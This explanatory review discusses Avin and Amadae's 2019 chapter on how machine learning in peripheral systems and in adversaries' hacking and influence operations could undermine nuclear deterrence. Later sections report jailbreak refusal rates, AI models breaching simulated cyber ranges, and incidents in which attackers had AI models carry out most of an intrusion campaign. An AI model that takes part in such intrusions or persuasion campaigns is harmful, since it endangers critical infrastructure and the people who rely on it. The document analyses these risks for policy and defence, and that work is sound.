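# Avin and Amadae on machine learning, nuclear weapons, computers and people

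## What is the chapter, and what does a reader need to know first?

*Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons, computers and people* is a 2019 essay by Shahar Avin and S. M. Amadae on how machine learning, software that works out its own rules from data, affects the risk of nuclear war. Avin and Amadae focus on the systems that inform nuclear decisions (satellites, simulators, intelligence computers and news networks) and on the soldiers, contractors, officials and voters who run, fund or influence the forces. Most earlier writers had asked what would happen if a state put machine learning into the systems that launch and deliver the weapons. A state that puts machine learning into the systems that inform its decisions gives attackers new ways to break in. Attackers who have machine learning can also hack those systems and manipulate the people involved with less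 effort, even if the defender uses none. In either case, a government may lose its grounds for trusting its own deterrent and then act rashly in a crisis.

Avin and Amadae focus on peripheral systems because machine learning is more likely to appear there than in the core systems, which militaries already guard closely and hesitate to automate. They do not claim that the launch chain is safe.

The essay is chapter 13 (pages 105–118) of Vincent Boulanin's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published the book in May 2019. The authors' manuscript, which also circulates, is numbered chapter 12. Boulanin, a SIPRI researcher, planned three volumes by region. This first volume has 14 contributors from Europe, Russia and the United States; South Asian and East Asian experts were to write the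 other two.

The chapter is a conceptual policy essay. Avin and Amadae ran no experiment, built no model and put no probability on any outcome they describe. They reason from published work on computer security and nuclear policy, and illustrate their reasoning with two invented scenarios in which a "country A" targets a "country B". They say they stay at this level because showing exactly how machine learning would cut the cost of attacking a real nuclear system would require information that is partly or entirely classified. That is a fair reason, but it means readers get an argument about where to look for danger without an estimate of how large the danger is.

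### Two workshops and two authors

The text grew out of two meetings in 2018. SIPRI held the first in Stockholm on 22–23 May, with funding from the Carnegie Corporation of New York. SIPRI says more than 35 academics, officials, and military and technical experts attended, from 14 countries including Russia, China, India and Pakistan. Most of the essays in the volume are developed from talks that contributors gave there.

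The second meeting took place in September at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), where Avin worked. Its title, "Plutonium, Silicon and Carbon", corresponds to the weapons, computers and people in the chapter's title. In a short account published while they were still sorting the material, CSER's staff endorsed a new report by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, on cyber threats to nuclear weapons and their command systems. They added that the workshop had also pointed to "significant risks at second- and higher-order systems", which is the chapter's thesis.

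The same account noted "worrying overlaps" with *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report on how attackers could use AI. Avin was one of the report's many co-authors, and he and Amadae cite it twice in the chapter, on the use of machine learning in attacks and on how easily such techniques spread.

Amadae came to the subject from the history of strategic thought. In *Deterrence*, Amadae (2015) traced how American strategists came to treat nuclear rivalry as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Amadae argued that mutual assured destruction, under which each side holds its weapons back for retaliation, cannot be sustained under that logic, which favors preparing to fight and prevail in a nuclear war. President Jimmy Carter made that posture official policy in 1980. In *Computable Rationality, NUTS,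 and the Nuclear Leviathan*, Amadae (2018) extended the argument to machines. If rational choice is only rule-following, a computer can do it as well as a general, and planners can spread command across a network of people and machines.

Both of these earlier works attack the theory behind deterrence. The chapter with Avin instead starts from the assumption that nuclear-armed states maintain deterrence chiefly for stability and security, and examines what might undermine either.

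### Deterrence and strategic stability

A state deters an attack by convincing the would-be attacker that it would retaliate and that the damage would outweigh any gain from the attack. The attacker has to believe that enough of the state's weapons would survive and that someone could still order their use. Deterrence can therefore fail even if no missiles are lost, because the orders cannot get through or the attacker thinks they cannot.

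Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear-armed state has an incentive to strike first. The classic account of how it breaks down is Thomas Schelling's *Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which Acton (2013) restates clearly in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*. If each of two states could destroy much of the other's arsenal by firing first, then in a crisis each has a reason to fire and knows that the other does too. Either may then strike because it fears being struck, and the two can end up in a war that neither intended to start. The same fear can also influence decisions over a longer period. In early 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the United States had examined a first-strike plan during the Berlin crisis the previous summer, and Acton counts this among the reasons he sent missiles to Cuba.

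During the cold war, Albert Wohlstetter and others objected that states go to war over politics and that the design of their arsenals is a side issue. Acton grants the point about politics, but once a quarrel is bad enough to make nuclear use a real prospect, it matters a good deal whether anyone feels pressed to shoot first.

Acton also complains that officials use "strategic stability" loosely. Some mean the absence of incentives to strike first or to build up forces, some the absence of any armed conflict between nuclear-armed states, and some generally peaceful and harmonious relations. Boulanin's volume uses the arms-control analyst Pavel Podvig's definition, that states are confident their adversaries could not undermine their nuclear deterrent, and extends it to cyber means. Avin and Amadae don't define the term, but their argument needs both Podvig's sense and the first of the senses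 Acton lists. A cyberattack, or the mere suspicion of one, damages a state's confidence in its deterrent, and a state that no longer trusts its ability to retaliate has a reason to strike first.

Acton also remarks that Cold War modellers concentrated on what they could count, such as the accuracy of missiles and the hardness of silos. Their models left out misperception, bad advice and poor communication, which also affect a decision to pre-empt. One would expect these failures from corrupted intelligence or a manipulated official, and so from the outer ring that interests Avin and Amadae.

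### The always/never requirement

Nuclear weapons must always be usable on legitimate orders and never usable without them. The defence magazine War on the Rocks credits the political scientist Peter Feaver with naming this the "always/never dilemma". In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2017), Feaver explained to a US Senate committee why making it easier to meet one requirement tends to make it harder to meet the other.

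A state that fears a surprise attack will kill its president or cut the lines to its forces can authorize field commanders in advance to launch. The enemy can then no longer disarm the country by striking its capital, which serves the "always" goal. But more people can now fire a weapon without permission, or by mistake in the confusion of battle. Arceneaux, who studies nuclear command systems, argues that states that delegate early in a crisis make nuclear use more likely, even if neither side has crossed a declared red line.

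Locks have the opposite effect. A permissive action link leaves a warhead inert until someone enters the right code, so a thief cannot use it. But a crew that cannot get the code in time cannot use it either. Feaver said that a deterrent that breaks down in this way would "fail impotent", and an adversary who expected that outcome would have good reason to strike early. He told the senators that no single balance is best, because the right balance shifts with technology and the state of the world.

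Avin and Amadae restate the requirement as a computer security policy on who may do what. Authorised personnel must always be able to detect a threat that calls for a nuclear response and to launch that response, while unauthorised personnel must never be able to launch. Detection matters because the power to launch is of little use to leaders who cannot tell whether an attack is under way. Including it in the requirement means that the state must protect every sensor, database and analyst that detection depends on.

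### From NC3 to NC4ISR

States try to meet the always/never requirement through nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, the core systems through which leaders receive warning and send orders to nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reports that, by some estimates, the American architecture has 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. An earlier version of the primer cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that sustaining and modernising them will cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034.

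A president's launch order is an act of command. Control includes the codes for permissive action links and the checks a crew uses to confirm that an order is genuine. A satellite that relays the order to a distant base is part of communications. The radars that track incoming missiles are also part of NC3, because they provide the warning to act on.

Avin and Amadae mostly use a longer abbreviation, NC4ISR, which adds computers, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. Computers include a simulator on which planners test a strategy, and intelligence includes an assessment of whether a rival is preparing its missiles. Surveillance is continuous watching, such as by a satellite that looks for launches, while reconnaissance is a look at something in particular, such as a photographic pass over one base. The two abbreviations aren't sharply separated, as the warning radars show. Avin and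 Amadae also broaden the longer one by counting the networks that bring news to the public and to civilian officials among its supporting systems, reasoning that news can affect a decision about war.

Avin and Amadae also count people as part of what an attacker can reach. Feaver had made a similar point to the Senate, saying that hardware matters less than the rules for using it, and that the rules matter less than "wetware", his word for the humans who have to carry them out.

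### Rules, learning and autonomy

An autonomous system is one that can perform a task without further human input once someone has switched it on. Engineers build such systems in two main ways, and the difference matters for security.

In the older approach, engineers write the rules by hand. A warning program might raise an alarm whenever an object rises from a known missile field faster than a set speed, and an engineer can read the rule to find out why the alarm went off. In machine learning, engineers instead supply many past examples, perhaps radar tracks labelled "missile" or "not a missile", and an algorithm searches for statistical patterns that separate the two groups. Boulanin's introductory chapter uses the example of cats and dogs, which people can tell apart at a glance, though they would struggle to put the difference into mathematics. A learning system can find that difference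 without their help.

Machine learning has two drawbacks. Engineers can inspect the learning algorithm far more thoroughly than they can inspect what it learned. The result also depends on the examples used for training, and Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency, another contributor to the volume, warns that very few examples exist for many important military problems. Nuclear attack is among the worst cases, since no one has recordings of a large missile strike from which a system could learn.

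The volume dates from 2019, before general-purpose language models came into wide use. Boulanin limits it to "narrow" AI, or programs for a single kind of task, and Avin and Amadae had this kind of software in mind.

### First-order and higher-order effects

First-order effects are the risks from putting autonomy or machine learning into nuclear command and control or into delivery systems. The standard example is an automated system for nuclear retaliation that the Soviet Union developed during the cold war. Petr Topychkanov of SIPRI reports in Boulanin's volume that Russia decided in 2011 to bring it back into use. If such a system misclassified an earthquake as an attack, few steps would separate the error from catastrophe.

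Higher-order effects are indirect. They come from using the same technologies in peripheral systems that affect nuclear decisions or forces. Suppose a learning program on a satellite chooses which images to send to the ground. If it discards the wrong images or mistakes trucks for missile launchers, analysts could miss a convoy of launchers leaving its garrison or report one that doesn't exist. The president's morning briefing would then be wrong, even though no one has automated any part of the launch chain.

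The distinction is not strict, because NC4ISR contains NC3. A learned model inside a missile-warning computer is a first-order matter by Avin and Amadae's definition, but it would also belong among the weaknesses they go on to describe in a state's own NC4ISR. Most of their examples, though, come from the periphery and need more explanation. It is easy to see how a faulty launch computer might start a war, but the steps that could lead there from a satellite's image filter or an official's news feed have to be spelled out.

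## How could machine learning weaken nuclear forces from the edges?

Avin and Amadae divide the higher-order risks into those that arise when a nuclear-armed state uses machine learning in its own NC4ISR and those that arise when an adversary uses it in attacks. These attacks may be hacking operations or influence campaigns, which are organised efforts to change the beliefs or decisions of another state's officials, personnel or public.

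### What a deterrent has to trust

The trusted computing base is the set of all protection mechanisms that a computer system relies on to enforce its security policy. Avin and Amadae take this definition from a 1985 US Department of Defense standard. The word "trusted" is slightly misleading, because it means only that the system depends on these mechanisms, whether or not they are reliable. If one of them fails, the system may be unable to enforce its policy.

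The policy for nuclear deterrence is the always/never requirement, which requires a state to detect threats, launch when authorised and never launch otherwise. Avin and Amadae conclude that the trusted computing base must include at least every critical NC4ISR system, by which they mean any system whose malfunction or compromise would undermine any of those conditions.

This definition fits poorly in an essay about the periphery. If a planning simulator or a news network is critical, the trusted computing base grows to include much of what a government reads and uses to think, and nobody can secure all of that. If it isn't critical, a weakness in it is not a weakness in the trusted computing base and doesn't belong in the first category. The definition works best if "peripheral" refers to a system's position and "critical" to what depends on it. An image filter on a satellite can then be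 both, because it is far from the launch chain but leaders may be unable to detect an attack without it. A newspaper's website is probably only peripheral.

The three conditions also leave a gap. Suppose an attacker feeds false data into a warning system, and a president who believes the country is under attack orders a launch. The policy has formally held, because an authorised person ordered the launch. The conditions exclude this outcome, arguably the worst one, only if "detect threats" also means avoiding false alarms.

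### Why learned software is harder to defend

A system's attack surface consists of all the points, human and technical, where an attacker can interact with it. Engineers protect a system partly by shrinking this surface. They remove functions, restrict who may do what, close off inputs, or "air-gap" the machine (physically separate it from any network).

Autonomous systems are harder to isolate because they need incoming data. A satellite that chooses which bases to photograph needs its own camera images, and perhaps weather data and reports from other sensors. Cutting those connections would make the satellite safer but stop it from doing its job. Avin and Amadae therefore expect that the usual precautions may not be workable wherever a military wants complex autonomous behaviour.

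Machine learning adds its own difficulty because engineers cannot inspect learned behaviour as closely as written rules. A learned model has no faulty line that they can correct, as they could in a hand-written program. For some hand-written code, they can even prove that certain kinds of flaw are absent.

Attackers can use an adversarial example, an input crafted to make a trained model give a wrong output. A pattern on a vehicle's roof might lead an image classifier to label a missile launcher as a lorry. Placing the pattern where a satellite's camera will see it may be enough, without breaking into the satellite. Avin and Amadae wrote in 2019 that researchers had studied the problem heavily for several years without finding a robust solution. They also expected the promise of new capabilities to put militaries under pressure to deploy such systems anyway.

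Recent results from language models suggest partial progress. For these models, the nearest equivalent to an altered image is a "jailbreak", a request worded to get help that developers trained the model to refuse. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* that its GPT-6 Astra model refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreaks, against 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve. The result is also only indirect evidence about military image classifiers, because they face altered images rather than worded requests. It gives no reason to think that developers now have the robust defence that was missing in 2019.

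### Why the periphery, and why entanglement matters

Avin and Amadae expect machine learning to reach satellites, simulators and news networks before it reaches the better-guarded core of NC3. Machine learning suits these outer systems because their work involves sorting more pictures, war games or articles than people can get through.

Avin and Amadae concede that it is not always easy to show how a breach of one such system could lead to an unauthorised launch or interfere with an authorised one. They reply that a well-funded and patient adversary can explore these systems, which is true but doesn't explain how a breach would have either effect.

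Entanglement is the use of the same satellites, sensors or networks for both nuclear and conventional missions. (Carnegie, the American think tank, uses the word more broadly to include missiles that can carry either kind of warhead.) Militaries often do not class entangled systems as nuclear, so they scrutinise those systems' security less. An attacker may also regard a strike on such a system as conventional, or not know that it has a nuclear role, while the target believes that its deterrent is under attack.

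Avin and Amadae draw here on Acton's *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018). The main example is the American fleet of early-warning satellites. In a passage quoted in The National Interest's *How Russia, China or America Could Accidentally Start a Nuclear War*, Acton explains that the United States used these only to detect launches of nuclear-armed missiles until the mid-1980s. They now also have several non-nuclear uses, including alerting regional missile defences. In a European war, Russia might attack the satellites just to get its conventional missiles past those defences. Acton says in Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear* that, to Americans, "it looks like Russia is preparing for nuclear war."

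Acton calls this mistake "misinterpreted warning" and adds a second mechanism, the "damage-limitation window". The United States plans to destroy some of an enemy's nuclear weapons before they can reach it, and needs its warning and command systems to do so. If it thought it was about to lose those systems, it might feel it had to act soon or give up the option. In a later preface, Acton stressed that such operations would almost certainly fail against Russia or China. The pressure could still arise, because political leaders may not realise how poor the odds are.

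Hacking makes misreading easier. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, points out that working out what malicious software is for can take longer than a crisis allows. Even if the victim establishes that the software can only collect information, the attacker could use the same security hole to do damage until someone finds and closes it. Malicious software could also spread by accident from a conventional network into a nuclear one.

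On this account, a government could misjudge an intrusion and authorise a launch without anyone stealing a weapon or blocking an order. The concession therefore weakens Avin and Amadae's argument less than it first appears to. Machine learning is still a secondary factor, since antisatellite weapons and human hackers already make entanglement dangerous. It matters here mainly because it could produce more intrusions for governments to misjudge.

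### When an attack becomes worth trying

The second category depends on the cost of an attack. No computer system is perfectly secure, so defenders add obstacles until an attack is too expensive or risky to be practical. If arming a weapon takes two people, an attacker must corrupt two insiders. If a machine is air-gapped, someone has to get physically close to it. Avin and Amadae call such a system "effectively secure". They argue that attackers could, in theory, use machine learning to lower the cost enough to make the same system "effectively insecure".

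A small calculation shows how. The formula and the figures are invented for illustration and do not come from Avin and Amadae. An attack pays when:

chance of success × gain > cost + chance of exposure × penalty

| | Without machine learning | With machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 5% | 10% |
| Gain if it succeeds | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **Expected gain** | **50** | **100** |
| Cost of the attack | 100 | 20 |
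| Chance of exposure | 40% | 20% |
| Penalty if exposed | 200 | 200 |
| **Expected cost** | **180** | **60** |

Machine learning makes the attack worth attempting, even though nine out of ten attempts still fail and the defender has not weakened any of its defences.

The result depends on the chance of exposure and the size of the penalty. If the attacker's tools are cheaper and more successful but no harder to detect, exposure stays at 40%, the expected cost is 100, and the attack only breaks even. At 20% exposure, the attack stops being profitable once the penalty reaches 400, and a state that feared nuclear retaliation might assign a far higher penalty.

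### Breaking into computers at scale

In Avin and Amadae's first scenario, country A wants a reliable way to monitor, degrade or disrupt many digital components of country B's NC4ISR. It begins with traditional intelligence work to learn which hardware and software B has installed, using machine learning to sift large volumes of mostly irrelevant trade, budget and procurement records. It then uses automation to search those products for flaws more quickly. Finally, it runs the operation through other people's computers, so that B will struggle to notice or trace it. Machine learning and automation extend abilities that country A already has, letting it do more with fewer trained staff, from further away and with less fear of discovery.

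Later evidence strongly supports the claim about finding flaws. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic said in its technical account that more than 99% had not yet been patched. The company also argues, rightly, that defenders can use the same ability to repair software, but a repair protects only those who install it.

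The evidence on complete intrusions has changed quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range simulates a company network that takes 32 steps to overrun, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed all the steps in 3 of 10 attempts, and was the first model to do so. The network had no active defenders, and AISI said it could not be sure that the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

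AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both OpenAI models had broken into it in every completed run. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. For GPT-6 Astra, the medians were 42.6 hours and $429.

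These figures cover only part of what an attack on a real network would cost. AISI turned off the models' safeguards and gave them network access at the start. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that the network was small, with no real users and nobody to respond to an intrusion, and that a router misconfiguration gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation from September, reports that the same model did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The missing human defenders and the router fault may explain part of the difference.

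Real attackers now use such tools too. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 targets, including government agencies. The model carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself, according to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss. *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (The Hacker News, 2025) reports that only some of the intrusions succeeded.

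A year later, Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks by AI agents. Four succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). The US cybersecurity agency CISA has responded to "numerous" incidents involving such tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators. In *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, Greig (2026) quotes the agency's finding that these tools increase the speed and scale of intrusions, almost exactly as Avin and Amadae predicted.

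Their prediction about deniability has done less well so far. In *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, Otto (2026) reports that, according to Google's threat researchers, the tools used in the attack sacrifice stealth for speed and leave noisy forensic traces. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored higher than its predecessor at attacking networks and exploiting flaws, but about the same at evading detection (52% against 51%). In the calculation above, cost has fallen and success has risen, but the chance of exposure may have barely changed. A state that cares about secrecy could build quieter tools than these hackers did, or use them more patiently.

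None of these tests or incidents involved a known nuclear command system. Acton thinks the networks used for nuclear operations are almost certainly among the most secure anywhere, but not perfectly secure. Public evidence is not enough to estimate an attack's cost or chance of success against them. It is more informative about contractors, civilian agencies and ordinary office networks, some of which belong to the outer ring that Avin and Amadae describe.

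### Manipulating the people around the weapons

In the second scenario, country A tries to change minds in country B. It may want to reduce the money and talent available to B's nuclear forces, or to make B less likely to answer an ambiguous threat with a nuclear attack. It targets people such as legislators who vote on budgets, senior officers who write plans for escalation, and young people considering a nuclear career. It works out what they believe, where they get those beliefs and which ones an outsider could shift. It then tests messages on them, measures the response and refines what works.

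Automation makes it easy to give each person a different message. Avin and Amadae imagine telling cautious communities about past nuclear accidents and telling supporters of small government what the arsenal costs. Country A might tempt possible recruits with other jobs. Forged videos could reinforce what an audience already wants to believe.

Much of this material could be true, and a domestic campaigner for disarmament might use it too. Avin and Amadae list arms control advocates among the people who make up the attack surface. The campaign differs from ordinary politics because a foreign government is secretly behind it, which is hard to detect from any single message. A government that treated the messages as the threat would end up policing legitimate debate about nuclear weapons.

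Language models can shift people's opinions in controlled experiments, but results differ on how much it helps to tailor arguments to the individual. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%, while personalising the arguments did less. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Salvi and colleagues found a larger benefit from tailoring in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), which studied online debates with 900 participants. GPT-4 with personal information about its opponents beat human debaters in 64% of the debates where one side was more persuasive than the other.

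Both experiments measured what members of the public said they believed after a conversation. Neither tested anyone like a general revising an escalation protocol, who has colleagues, training and classified briefings to weigh against a persuasive message. The experiments offer most support for the parts of the scenario about voters and potential recruits. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*, describes Chinese and North Korean state hackers already using AI for work that includes impersonating recruiters. This is espionage, not a campaign against a nuclear deterrent, but it shows how an attacker can reach skilled personnel individually.

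### How much of the danger is new?

Avin and Amadae say that both categories expand and amplify existing threats rather than introduce entirely new ones. During the cold war, states already looked for weaknesses in each other's nuclear information systems and tried to sway each other's publics. They say the scale is new, which may make some attacks feasible for the first time. This can matter because the cost of an attack can fall gradually for years with no effect until, past a certain point, the attack becomes worthwhile.

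Adversarial examples fit this description less well. Avin and Amadae call them "a new kind of vulnerability", with reason. Armies have always used camouflage and decoys to deceive observers, but a human analyst who spots a decoy can explain the trick to colleagues. A learned model may fail on a picture that looks normal to people, and every copy of the model may fail in the same way.

The number of possible attackers may be growing too. In 2025 AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models by 6 to 10 months in cyber ability. It later measured a narrower gap, but that was before the large jumps of spring 2026. Attackers who run a model on their own machines also have no account that a company such as Anthropic could notice and close. Acton warned in 2020 that a state in a crisis might blame its opponent for a third party's intrusion, and cheaper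 tools allow more third parties to intrude.

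## Why would this undermine deterrence, and would the proposed remedies work?

Avin and Amadae argue that hacking undermines deterrence because it depends on secrecy. Hackers have to stay hidden, since a victim who discovers a break-in can repair the flaw that allowed it. But a government that wants to deter an attack has to let its rivals see that it can retaliate. If someone may have secretly tampered with its command systems, the weapons its rivals can see no longer show what it could do.

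If a state doesn't know that an intruder has disabled part of its arsenal, it may make reckless threats that it cannot carry out. If it suspects an intruder, it may overestimate its own weakness and strike first while it still can. An inspection that finds nothing does little to rule out an intruder, because a skilled one would leave no trace. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer (2018), in *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age*, describe a computer hardware failure in 2010 that took 50 nuclear-armed missiles in Wyoming offline for nearly an hour. Nobody had attacked the missiles, but during a crisis officers might not have been sure of that.

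Avin and Amadae add that attacking computers takes far less money and talent than building a credible nuclear deterrent, and that international rules restrict it less. Existing deterrence relationships are mostly between pairs of states. If a third state, perhaps one without nuclear weapons, can impair one side's forces, neither side can be sure of the balance between them.

### An advantage that the attacker cannot reveal

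Avin and Amadae thank the political scientist Jon Lindsay for sharing unpublished work. A month after their chapter appeared, Lindsay's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (2019) set out a stricter version of the argument, which he called the "cyber commitment problem". Rivals can usually find a settlement that both prefer to war if they roughly agree on how the war would go, but a secret cyberattack destroys that agreement.

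Suppose two states dispute territory worth an invented 100 points to each. Both expect an even chance of winning a war that would do 20 points of damage to each side. War is then worth 30 to each, so both would accept any division that gives them at least 30. Now suppose the first state secretly disables the second's missiles. It expects to win nine times out of ten and to suffer only 10 points of damage, so it values war at 80. The second state doesn't know this, so it still insists on at least 30. No division of 100 can satisfy both. The first state could reveal its advantage, but the second would then repair its systems and the advantage would disappear.

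In Avin and Amadae's account, the victim makes both errors. In Lindsay's scenario, the attacker may have judged everything correctly, so clear thinking would not be enough to prevent the war. Lindsay lists 21 routes from a cyber operation to nuclear escalation and considers this one the most dangerous, but stresses that all of them are very unlikely.

Lindsay is more doubtful that cheap tools will bring in many new actors. An attack on NC3 takes long reconnaissance, knowledge of the particular system, rehearsal, and a way to monitor the intrusion. Stuxnet, the sabotage software aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment, took years to prepare, and an operational nuclear force should be a harder target. An attacker would also want a fallback in case the operation failed. Lindsay therefore expects such attacks mainly from other nuclear powers. AI has since made it much easier to find flaws in software,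 but an attacker still needs a replica of a rival's command network to rehearse on. Lindsay does accept that propaganda and agitation on social media, which many more actors can manage, could confuse leaders in a crisis.

### A wargame with 580 players

Researchers have no large set of real attacks on nuclear command systems to study. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran a wargame instead, with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario the neighbour stirs up a revolt in a border region and claims the territory. In the second it invades and mobilises its nuclear forces.

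The researchers randomly assigned teams to four groups. One group received an "exploit", a covert means of cutting off the neighbour's ability to launch. Another learned of a "vulnerability": the neighbour had the same means against them. A third group had both, and the fourth had neither. The instructions for the exploit and the vulnerability were almost identical, describing the attack in each case as likely to succeed but of uncertain duration.

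| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert (first scenario) | Used nuclear weapons (second scenario) |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

These results count against the claim that fear of compromise leads to a first strike. No team cited fear about its own command system in its written plan as a reason to use nuclear weapons. Among players who had only the vulnerability, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said it made them more restrained.

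The exploit was more dangerous. In the second scenario, 82% of the teams with only an exploit used it, as did 92% of those that also had a vulnerability. Just over 30% of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway. Of the 43 teams that planned to disable or destroy the neighbour's nuclear forces, 39 included a cyberattack. Avin and Amadae worried about false confidence in the victim, but in this game the attacker was overconfident.

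Vulnerability also did harm in another way, because some teams responded to it by automating launch or letting junior commanders launch without further orders. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if the neighbour had attacked only the team's command system. Fear of hackers can therefore push a state towards the automation that Avin and Amadae want to prevent.

The game did not test half of Avin and Amadae's mechanism, in which a state makes reckless threats because it doesn't know it is vulnerable, since every vulnerable team knew about its vulnerability. The players' restraint is also less reassuring than it looks, because some held back out of doubt that their weapons would work. A real government might believe that its missiles work today but may not tomorrow, which would put more pressure on it to act. The teams also faced no live opponent, and the researchers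 deliberately made the exploit more powerful than a real one would probably be.

### Why not threaten nuclear retaliation?

Another proposed remedy is to deter cyberattacks by threatening nuclear retaliation. Avin and Amadae attribute this approach to the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the first Trump administration's statement of nuclear policy. They reject it because deterrence has a poor record against spying and covert action, which cyber operations resemble. The threat also creates one more way for a false alarm to start a nuclear war. A government may fail to notice an intrusion, mistake a fault for one or blame the wrong state.

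A defender of the review could reply that the threat is meant only for the gravest attacks. If Lindsay is right, few states could carry out such attacks, which would make the culprit easier to identify. That is a reasonable defence of a threat against open sabotage. It doesn't help with an intruder who stays hidden in a network for years, or with a manipulated news feed, because a threat to answer either with nuclear weapons would not be believable.

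### What a state can do alone

Avin and Amadae instead propose measures that a state can take by itself. They group these by target and by whether they apply in peacetime (protect), when someone probes the system (detect) or after an attack (respond). The table below lists some of them.

| Target | Protect | Detect | Respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision procedures | More time to decide; secure communication; no autonomy or machine learning | Routine tests and simulations | Quarantine, attribute, evaluate |
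| NC3 | Isolation; redundancy; formally verified software; no autonomy or machine learning | Monitoring and testing | Quarantine, use backups, buy time |
| Nuclear intelligence and surveillance | Redundant sensors that detect different physical signals; no autonomy or machine learning | Monitoring and testing | Quarantine, decouple, use backups |
| Conventional intelligence and surveillance | Risk assessment; treat as nuclear if entangled | Monitoring, which may use machine learning | Quarantine, decouple, use backups |

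Avin and Amadae's firmest rule is the ban on autonomy and machine learning, which they want written into procurement policy. They permit machine learning for conventional surveillance and for monitoring infrastructure, supply chains, personnel and public opinion. The rule about entangled systems could extend the ban a long way, because so many satellites serve both nuclear and conventional missions. They are more flexible on this point and would accept, at a minimum, a cost–benefit analysis and a full risk assessment before a state uses these methods in conventional surveillance.

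Avin and Amadae present their proposed ban on machine learning as an endorsement of a Nuclear Threat Initiative recommendation, and cite a page of Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer's report. That page lists the report's recommendations, but none of them is such a ban. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer ask governments to weigh the benefits of automating and networking critical systems against the added vulnerability. The ban is Avin and Amadae's own proposal, so their own arguments have to justify it.

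Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, describes a benefit of machine learning that a ban might lose. Early nuclear warning relied on a few satellites, so losing one was serious. A modern network has many sensors, and machine learning can combine their data and keep the picture usable when some of them fail. An attacker would have to break into many different devices to blind the whole network. But Schneider also finds a weakness that Avin and Amadae would expect, which is that the data flow into a few processing centres whose algorithms are especially open to manipulation. If operators don't understand how an algorithm reached its result, a small falsification could make them distrust everything it produces. Schneider considers attacks on trust in data the most dangerous kind.

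On this evidence, the ban is easier to defend for software that decides what an analyst sees than for software that looks for intruders. Avin and Amadae would let a state use machine learning to watch for attacks on its infrastructure, but not on its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), where a missed intrusion would matter most. A detector that only alerts a human and cannot alter or block messages would add less risk, although an attacker could still trigger false alarms until operators began to ignore it.

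Schneider argues that separating nuclear and conventional networks reduces the danger of accidental escalation, but also makes it clearer to an attacker which network to hit. If the nuclear network depends on a few central hubs, this clarity can encourage a deliberate first strike. Separation is safest when the nuclear network also has many independent routes, but that is the most expensive design.

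More time to decide helps even if nobody can tell whether hackers have tampered with a warning. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer report that their study group debated letting a president order retaliation that would take effect after, say, ten hours, and only if officials had confirmed the attack. The president could cancel the order if the warning proved false. Critics in the group feared that a delayed order would be easier to give, that cancelling it might fail, or that news of it might provoke an attack.

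### Restraint between rivals

A state can keep machine learning out of its own systems, but it cannot stop a rival from using machine learning to attack them. Avin and Amadae therefore propose three norms for nuclear-armed states: securing their NC3 and NC4ISR systems to the best available standard, denouncing and refraining from offensive cyber operations, and limiting the use of autonomy and machine learning as weapons, above all in hacking and influence campaigns. They extend the third norm beyond military uses because techniques developed in one field are easily used in another.

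Avin and Amadae also want rivals to share defensive technology and good practice. The United States could lose more than anyone if a bug or a third party's attack made part of Russia's nuclear command system malfunction, so it benefits if Russia's systems are secure. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer support the point by warning that it may be destabilising if one state secures its systems far better than its rivals do.
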